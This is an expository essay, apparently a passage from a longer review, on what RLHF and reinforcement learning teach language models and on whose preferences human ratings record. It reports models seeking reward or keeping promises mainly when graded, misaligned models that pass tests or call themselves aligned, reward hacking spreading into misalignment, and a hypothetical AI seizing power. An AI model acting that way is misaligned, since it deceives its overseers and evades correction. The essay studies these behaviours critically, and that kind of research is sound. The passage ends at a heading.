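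But the o3 result may not hold for every model. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. One small project can't overturn the larger study, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or not enough for the method to detect.

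These experiments bear only indirectly on human ratings. The grader in the documents scores code automatically, and the researchers chose coding partly because its tasks contain clear cues, such as tests, about what earns reward. A human rater's preferences are harder to infer. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested and note that the pattern may differ elsewhere. A model trained with RLHF might be most aware of rewards in conversation, or it might just follow habits that satisfy users without thinking about a grader.

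The best evidence that models learn to aim at reward therefore comes from training that had little to do with human approval. This weakens the case against RLHF in particular. It also means that developers can't avoid the problem by replacing human raters with automatic checks.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses why such a disposition would spread. It presents a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

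The general mechanism resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average level = covariance(trait, weight) / average weight

The weight here is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. The previous section's formula for sycophancy is the special case where the trait is agreement. A trait can become more common without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that score well. But training can't increase a trait that never appears, such as reasoning about the grader in the case of Turner's robot.

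Variety matters because it reduces the practice a model gets at tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 practice attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task. The model then has 1,000 attempts to improve a trick that works on one kind. With 1,000 kinds, it has only 10. In either case, it can use all 10,000 attempts to get better at working out what the grader wants, if practice on one kind of task carries over fully to the others.

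*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, examines this comparison in detail. In the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more effective than task-specific skills or improves faster. With enough variety in the training tasks, this can happen even if reward-seeking was very rare at the start, though the rarer it was, the more variety it needs. The result assumes that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The work consists of mathematics and simulations, with no experiments on language models. One reader commented that arithmetic carries over well too, so variety should also favor general skills that developers want.

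The mathematics does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it could apply to human ratings. Conversations cover a huge range of topics, and raters' tastes, such as a liking for confident answers, may be much the same across them. A model could then get higher ratings on almost every prompt by working out what a rater would like. A habit of sounding confident could also raise its ratings, without any thought about raters. The theory predicts that general strategies will spread, but it does not predict which of these two a model trained on ratings would learn.

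## Does RLHF change a model's values or only its manner?

RLHF scores what a model writes, regardless of the process inside the model that produced it. Critics fear that this leaves the underlying model untouched. A well-known cartoon illustrates the fear with a shoggoth, a shapeless monster covered in eyes, holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents what pretraining built by teaching a network to predict internet text, and the mask represents what RLHF added.

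### The monster and the mask

Shoggoths come from H.P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert recounts that their makers bred them as servants, but they developed minds of their own and rebelled. The Twitter user Tetraspace first drew the AI version on December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT launched. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the drawing was a reply to a remark that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. It showed two monsters, one labeled "GPT-3" and the other, wearing a smiley-face mask, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF".

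In February 2023 another user, anthrupad, drew the most widely shared version. In it, the monster represents pretraining, a human face growing out of it represents fine-tuning on example answers, and RLHF is only the smiley, the "cherry on top". Elon Musk posted a shoggoth that month and deleted it after about 72,000 likes. The *New York Times* profiled the meme in May. In June the *Economist* published an essay by Farrell and Shalizi, *Behold the AI shoggoth*, which argued that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older.

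People who share the cartoon usually mean that RLHF changes little in the model, that the change is easy to undo, and that something with aims of its own lies underneath. The last claim matters most, because superficial good manners would be much more worrying in a hostile system than in one with no aims of its own.

### How deep does the training go?

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any reinforcement learning. Raters found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with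 RLHF, 65 percent of the time.

So a developer can produce an assistant's manner with very little data and no RLHF. Restraint was harder to teach this way. Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were in some way toxic or malicious. The model answered 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten among them that had malicious intent.

Later work kept part of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and formatting stop improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough to make a base model (one with only pretraining) safe and non-toxic, but not to match the fully trained model on mathematics or truthfulness. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via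 Task Complexity* (2026) defines the hypothesis more exactly, in terms of the length of the program needed to get good performance from a model. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, and later training makes the necessary program much shorter.

Those studies mostly concern abilities, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines conduct. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request. Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96 percent of cases. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but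 I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening words.

Qi and colleagues explain why RLHF would take this shortcut. RLHF scores replies that the model itself produces, so if 999 replies in 1,000 already open with a refusal, only one in 1,000 can teach the model to recover from a bad start. Example answers written by human experts don't teach this either, because nobody naturally starts to help with something harmful and then refuses.

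This was a finding about small models from 2023 and 2024, but it has lasted. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that fine-tuning on examples and direct preference optimization both change mainly the early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as known that current models' safety training is shallow. But developers can do better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens.

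A model whose conduct is shallow may still have a deeper grasp of what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful reply goes on, it becomes easier to tell from a harmless one by the model's internal states. The signal was far stronger at the markers that open the assistant's turn than in the text of the reply. The model evidently has the information, but training has failed to connect it to what the model does next.

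### Do ratings change the opinions a model expresses?

Refusing a request is a narrow kind of behavior. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took throughout training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. It measured a model's "value" on a topic as the average probability that its answers supported it, opposed it or stayed neutral.

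Fine-tuning on example answers caused most of the change in the models' values, and did so early in training. One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on real conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of that shift came in the first tenth of the training. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration when trained on a different set of examples. Training on preferences afterward usually changed little. In anthrupad's drawing, the human face (fine-tuning on examples) would therefore matter more than the smiley (RLHF).

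Bhatia and colleagues trace this to the data. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so the comparisons contain little information about which values to adopt. When the researchers built pairs with a clear contrast in values, preference training did change the model's positions. Even with standard data, reinforcement learning against a reward model raised support on climate change by 20 points.

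That is awkward for both sides. Ratings can change more than politeness, but they often don't, because nobody has asked the raters about much else. A stance on immigration is also only an expressed opinion, which a model could adopt as readily as a polite tone.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Trained behavior can be undone, which many people take as proof that it was a mask. The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues, later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. According to the abstract, the resulting models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on topics unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

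The effect was broad, but its rate varied with the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), misaligned answers made up 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The models therefore seem to have learned more from what the code implied about the kind of person who would write it than from the code itself.

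Pessimists can cite this result because training on code was enough to overturn a model's good behavior on everything else. If RLHF had given the model firm values, they should have survived that training. But the effect doesn't depend on RLHF. In a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that base models show it too, and are more misaligned than assistants when both are evaluated the same way.

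Yudkowsky offers optimists some surprising support. In remarks that John Clark (2025) quoted on a mailing list, he called the result "*possibly*" the best AI news of the year so far. It suggested to him that "all good things are successfully getting tangled up with each other", including secure code. If a model stores good conduct as one connected thing, training it on some of that conduct may teach it the rest, but a bad lesson can spread the same way.

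The misaligned models also didn't behave like an alien with plans. An alien hiding its real aims would have little reason to praise Hitler in answer to an ordinary question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the same post, described the models as having learned to be "performatively evil in general". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, likewise saw stereotyped evil with no strategy behind it.

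Work on the models' internals supports this reading. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity, the "toxic persona" feature, that researchers could strengthen or weaken to make a model more or less misaligned. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a related set of patterns in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four open models, harmful fine-tuning also suppresses features tied to the assistant's identity.

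So there was something beneath the assistant, but it was a stock villain, one of many characters the model had learned from human writing.

Bad conduct is easy to train away too. OpenAI's researchers reversed the misalignment with a small amount of harmless training data, some of it unrelated to alignment. If good and bad conduct are both easy to remove, we can't infer from ease of removal which one reflects the model's real values.

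Some misaligned models can appear aligned, which is the closest this research comes to showing that a model's manner can mask its values. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, including later training on harmless data, can leave a model that passes general tests but still misbehaves on prompts resembling the ones that corrupted it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some misaligned models produce harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned. In both cases, researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave badly, so the results don't show that ordinary RLHF leaves a bad disposition hidden behind good manners.

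### A simulator with no face of its own

On an older account, there is no monster hidden behind the model's manner. In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a base model continues text, and in doing so simulates whoever might have written it, but is neither an agent with goals nor a machine that answers questions. Scott Alexander popularized the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* in January 2023. In one of his examples, a model gave a dumb answer to a question, then a smart one when the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, because the second prompt gave it a different text to complete.

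On this view, a chatbot trained with RLHF is still a simulator. Raters rewarded it for playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, so it now plays that character by default. When it says that it is a language model, it is playing a character, just as it is when it says that it is Darth Vader, except that the first statement happens to be true.

Lambert records an exchange on LessWrong that exposes the weak point in the shoggoth metaphor. One user asked why there should be a real shoggoth rather than "masks all the way down". The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. Gwern must be right that something does the computing, but it need not want anything. Alexander compares the model to physics, which makes events happen without preferring any of them.

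Alexander notes that an agent can be dangerous even if a model is only simulating it. An AI playing a helpful assistant might seize power so that it could help everyone, including people who had refused its help.

### How training selects and holds a character

Three Anthropic researchers have since turned the simulator idea into a more testable theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects one of them and refines it. This would explain emergent misalignment, since writing flawed code unasked is evidence of a malicious or careless character. They leave open whether the character accounts for everything the model does, and compare several possibilities:

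- *Shoggoth*: the network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant.
- *Operating system*: the network runs the character as a computer runs a program, and all the aims belong to the character.
- *Router*: the network has learned a simple rule for choosing among characters, and the rule itself serves some end.

The router, the rule that selects which character a model plays, deserves more attention in arguments about masks. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so the user is misled even though neither character lies. Training on approval could in principle produce a similar router, one that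 switches to whichever character will please the user.

Marks and colleagues find some of the evidence informative but don't think it settles the matter. Outside a chat format, trained models mostly continue text just as base models do, with no sign of a hidden agent trying to act. That counts against the strong shoggoth view. Another result counts against the idea that only manner has changed, because the assistant's preferences affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many such pairs, its base model typically split close to evenly between the two results.

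Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly models hold the assistant character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. The activity varied mainly along one direction, which tracked how closely each role resembled the default assistant. The same direction already existed in base models, where it favored helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

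Models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question. The role also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant. Keeping the models' activity within the assistant's normal range cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent without reducing the models' abilities.

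Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. This is good evidence that the persona is a thin mask, but not that there is a monster beneath it. When the researchers pushed the models away from the persona, Qwen's replies were written as if by an economist born in São Paulo, while Llama and Gemma produced mystical prose. If each model had a single hidden agent, that agent's aims should have appeared however the researchers pushed the model.

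### People also learn manners from approval

Alexander ends his essay by applying the cartoon to people. He suggests that babies start out as prediction machines, and that their parents' rewards and punishments shape them into a character that pleases others, which in his own case "is called 'Scott'". On his account, people play the character for so long that they forget they are anything else.

He offers this as speculation, but it answers one version of the charge. We don't call a woman's honesty fake because her parents praised her for it as a child. Approval can evidently help produce real values, so training a model on approval doesn't prove that it has only manners.

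The comparison with children can't show that RLHF succeeds in the same way. Approval also teaches some people to be hypocrites. Children also start with inborn drives, perhaps including the "Approval Reward" that Byrnes thinks underlies pride in one's honesty, while a language model starts with what it learned from text.

### What would separate a mask from a character?

*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* rejects the question, arguing that it makes sense to talk about an AI's own values only after unrestricted conflict between AIs has forced them to pursue fixed ends. The coin-flip result suggests otherwise, because a preference that appears even where nobody trained it is worth calling a value, or at least the beginning of one.

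If the assistant is a character, its traits should persist when they stop earning reward. The late version of o3 failed this test because it kept its promises mostly when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. That version had no safety training, so the result is evidence of a risk in reinforcement learning in general more than a finding about RLHF. Testing an ordinary assistant the same way, before and after training on human ratings, would be much more relevant.

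A real trait should also affect what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents to give a model a belief that was meant to keep reward hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. Behavioral tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but when it learned to hack its rewards, the misalignment spread anyway. Developers who test only what an assistant says about honesty could likewise mistake a shallow trait for a real one.

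The best evidence for a shoggoth would be a set of aims inside the network that stayed the same across characters and that changed the model's behavior when researchers suppressed it. The persona studies instead found patterns for particular characters and traits. But Marks and colleagues warn that their tools may find familiar patterns more easily than alien ones, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those from later training. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could give models aims that belong to no character, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

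## Whose preferences do the ratings record?

The ratings used to train a model come from particular people following particular instructions. Critics argue that these people are too few and too unrepresentative to stand in for humanity. Two datasets from 2022, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, come with unusually detailed descriptions of their raters.

### Two pools of raters

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic invited US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and hired others through Upwork. At one stage about 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data.

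Both companies surveyed their raters anonymously. Anthropic reported separately on its select workers, who regularly received priority tasks, and on a larger group who mostly tried to provoke harmful answers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, select workers | Anthropic, other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 65 or older | 0% | 0% | 2% |
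| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |

The pools had little in common except that few raters were older and most had degrees. Among OpenAI's respondents, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, or about three people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a survey of 21 raters from OpenAI's research on summarizing text two years earlier, who were more likely to be White and American. The figures published for the 2022 pools don't cover religion, income or politics, so nobody can use them to check the common complaint that raters are liberal.

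These surveys are also four years old, so they don't show who rates current assistants. Some public datasets have become more open since then. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites HelpSteer2, which at first included only the average of five raters' scores and now includes each rater's score. But a company can publish a research dataset like this without saying who rates its products.

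### The employer's standard

OpenAI's raters had to pass a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already labeled, and the researchers looked for at least 75 percent agreement with their labels. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts. Someone whose judgment differed too much from the researchers' was therefore unlikely to get the job.

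Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Such a change can alter the ratings even if the raters' own preferences stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

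The screening may have mattered less than it seems. OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies without giving them the test, and its members agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the screened raters' 73 percent. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the four training groups 72.4 percent of the time, and of raters in the fifth group 69.6 percent.

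So people hired in similar ways wanted similar things from the model, at least on the requests OpenAI's customers sent. Only about 1 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment and about 8 percent for opinionated content, so raters with sharply different politics would have had few chances to show those differences.

Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose them for the quality of their conversations rather than their agreement with researchers. Researchers and workers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Even so, Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", showed them examples of good and bad answers, and wrote to its select workers daily.

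An employer's standard isn't necessarily worse than a rater's own. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and the company's detailed instructions warned them that the model invented such links. But a company that writes the standard can't present the ratings as the public's independent judgment.

### Do models share their raters' opinions?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The score for a question is

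alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer choices and W is how far, on average, one set of answers must move along the scale to match the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

The table shows average scores for OpenAI's base model davinci, which had only pretraining, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF.

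| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003 was a worse match for *every* group, and the gap was smallest for liberals and the very liberal. The match was worse partly because the model usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, which overstates his support even among Democrats. People often cite this result as evidence that RLHF made models liberal, but the model didn't lean left on everything, and its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

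Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the young, educated raters in the InstructGPT survey. They warned against concluding that the raters caused the match, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or raters used for its commercial models. There are other reasons for doubt. Only about three of the survey's respondents were American, so the rater pool is an unlikely source of American liberal opinion. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models and remained closest to moderates. People over 65 were a poor match for every model, including base models, which no rater had influenced, so a lack of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

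A better test is to train the same model on different people's feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) did this with seven model architectures. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Training on women's feedback lowered toxicity by 0.035 compared with training on men's. These effects are small but statistically significant, and feedback on emotional awareness didn't change toxicity, or vice versa. The raters' identity therefore affects a model's tone, but this experiment didn't measure its effect on political opinions.

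*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) had 11 models judge text as a member of a particular group would. Naming the group helped base models imitate its judgments in nearly every case. After instruction tuning, it still helped for White people and men, but it made the models worse at imitating Black people, Asian people and women, mainly when judging offensiveness. The tuning caused this change, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the raters were responsible, because instruction tuning usually includes example answers as well as ratings.

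The example answers may shape a model's opinions more than the ratings do. They usually did when Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration. At OpenAI, the same contractors wrote the examples and ranked the outputs, so they may have influenced the model's opinions more through the examples than through the rankings.

Pretraining text also affects how models behave. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models from Meta and Alibaba with human content moderators and found similar mismatches across companies and model sizes. It attributes the pattern to the moderation tasks or the models' training text, because a quirk of one company's model couldn't explain it.

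### Differences between countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from a much wider public. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial topic, and scored each answer from 1 to 100 without guidelines on what makes an answer good.

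Where people lived affected which models they preferred. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy. Rankings also varied by topic. One model did well in conversations about controversies and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

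PRISM measures what people prefer, so it doesn't show how much a model would change if a company trained it on their ratings. Studies of finished models find large differences in how well they match opinion in different countries, but these don't follow the raters' nationalities in any obvious way. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the models resembled one another and consistently matched opinion poorly in certain countries, including Egypt, Iraq, Myanmar and Bangladesh. It suggests that similar training text made the models alike. Yet Bangladeshis were one of the two largest nationalities in OpenAI's 2022 survey of its raters. Those raters worked on an older model, but the mismatch suggests that hiring people from a country doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect its opinions.

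### How a mild majority wins

Even if the raters are perfectly chosen, combining their preferences is still a problem. Suppose 60 percent of raters mildly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to everyone else. The other 40 percent strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 5 to each of them and 0 to the majority. The average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for B. But each comparison records only which answer a rater picked, so A wins 60 percent of the time and gets the higher reward.

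The reward gap is about 0.41, the same as when 60 percent of raters believed a popular myth. Comparisons don't show whether a majority is mistaken or has a mild preference.

More comparisons don't help. If B were worth only 1.2 to each person in the minority, its average benefit would be 0.48 and A would be the better choice, yet everyone would pick the same answers as before. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The difficulty comes from what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who gave the rating.

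One example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users get slightly better advice, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

Both companies had some data on the strength of preferences. OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers, but OpenAI trained its reward model on the rankings. Anthropic's raters could say how strongly they preferred an answer, but Anthropic removed the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

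Using the strength of raters' preferences would help only if it meant the same thing for everyone. One person's 7 may be another's 5, and people who know that strong feelings count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It is sometimes safer for a reward model to ignore how strongly people feel.

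Comparisons can still give the right order in ordinary cases. If personal tastes vary in the same way for every answer, the learned rewards rank answers by average benefit under fairly mild conditions. Tastes may vary roughly that way for explanations of inflation, but they don't for the Pell Grant, where one answer matters enormously to a particular group.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

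When there are more than two answers, standard preference learning ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Since a higher reward means a higher predicted share, the answers that win most often get the highest rewards. The proof assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often and have unlimited data.

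The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, a slightly worse version of B, to the earlier example. Everyone prefers B to the new answer, and the 60 percent still like A best.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against worse B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Worse B | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

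B now gets the highest reward, although most people still prefer A and nobody has changed their mind. B does have the greater average benefit, but it gets the highest reward only because of which third answer the developer included.

Raters can also manipulate the result. If A's supporters falsely said that they preferred the worse version to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win. A paid rater judging explanations of inflation has little reason to do this, but users who know that their feedback trains a chatbot's answers about abortion might do it.

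Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers other rules. Replace the worse version of B with a compromise, answer C, which is worth 0.5 to everyone:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of wins | 60% | 40% | 50% | A |
| Average benefit | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Benefit to the worse-off group | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | C |

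The rules pick different answers, and each has a reasonable moral case. A developer who uses the standard method has chosen the first rule, perhaps without realizing it. Comparisons aren't enough to apply the other rules, which also require measuring how much each answer is worth to different people.

### Wider pools and records of disagreement

Many critics recommend recruiting more raters from more groups. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting random groups of PRISM participants choose their favorite model, then measuring how well it suited everyone else. Larger groups tended to choose better. All-male groups chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size did. However, groups of 100 White participants seemed to choose slightly better models for the whole population than representative groups did, while leaving non-White participants worse off, a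 harm that a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

Representative pools are also hard to build. PRISM participants all spoke English, and the sample still skewed White, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and its raters outside India were native speakers of the local language. But according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, raters had to write their free-form comments in English so that managers could check quality. This excluded people who speak no English.

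A wider pool of raters can't make one model suit everyone. When US participants in PRISM saw several models side by side, even the most popular one was their first choice only 45 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system could align with everyone's preferences at once, and suggested building models that could adapt to different groups.

Researchers have since proposed versions of this. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to train separate reward models for countries such as Chile and South Africa. *PALMs* (2026) trains one language model per country on Community Alignment data. A national model still has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and the 45 percent figure comes from a single country.

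Another approach uses a single model to record disagreement. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when trained only on the helpfulness data and 77 percent when trained only on the harmlessness data, but just 53 percent when trained on both. The method detected the conflict without any information that raters had used different criteria.

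They then scored each answer by the low end of its range. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25 percent of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The cautious version of one distributional model did so in 13 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. This is good evidence that recording disagreement can make a model safer. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't establish that the method would protect a social minority.

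Developers can more easily tell whose preferences the ratings record if they keep the raters' identities and individual choices. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends releasing each rater's labels and choosing raters who reflect the people who will use the model. At OpenAI, usually only one contractor labeled each comparison, so the data couldn't show where raters disagreed.

### Would a perfectly representative pool help?

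If every adult on Earth rated the model's answers, the ratings would still reflect myths that most people believe and preferences that people might regret. Kirk and colleagues note that some participants wanted a more humanlike chatbot despite evidence that this can harm users. Asking more people doesn't by itself give any of them the information and time for reflection that idealized values require.

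A more representative pool of raters could still help in two ways. First, people know things about their own lives that others don't, such as how much a student from a poor family needs to hear about grants, and a wider pool can use that knowledge to correct mistakes that a narrow pool shares. Second, any attempt to work out what humanity would want on reflection has to start from what people are like now, and forty contractors are a poor starting point no matter how long they reflect.

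A wide pool of raters also shows where people disagree. This matters for Yudkowsky's proposal in particular, because his AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. A small pool, screened for agreement with its employer, can make a contested question look settled. PRISM participants largely agreed that models should be factual and helpful, rating the importance of such qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for the importance of value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely.

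But even complete data on disagreement can't show which disagreements would remain after reflection. Two people who rate an answer about abortion differently might agree if they knew more, or might never agree. Gabriel's search for fair principles was meant for people who never will. For them, the justification for a representative pool of raters is instead that people affected by a system should have a say in how it behaves, whether or not their ratings bring it closer to idealized values.

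## Do quick ratings match what people want on reflection?

A person who rates an answer immediately may not know its consequences, may be acting on impulse, or may have no real preference between the options. More information helps when the person doesn't know the consequences, and more thought may help when they are acting on impulse, but neither can reveal a preference they didn't have.

### Rating advice before and after acting on it

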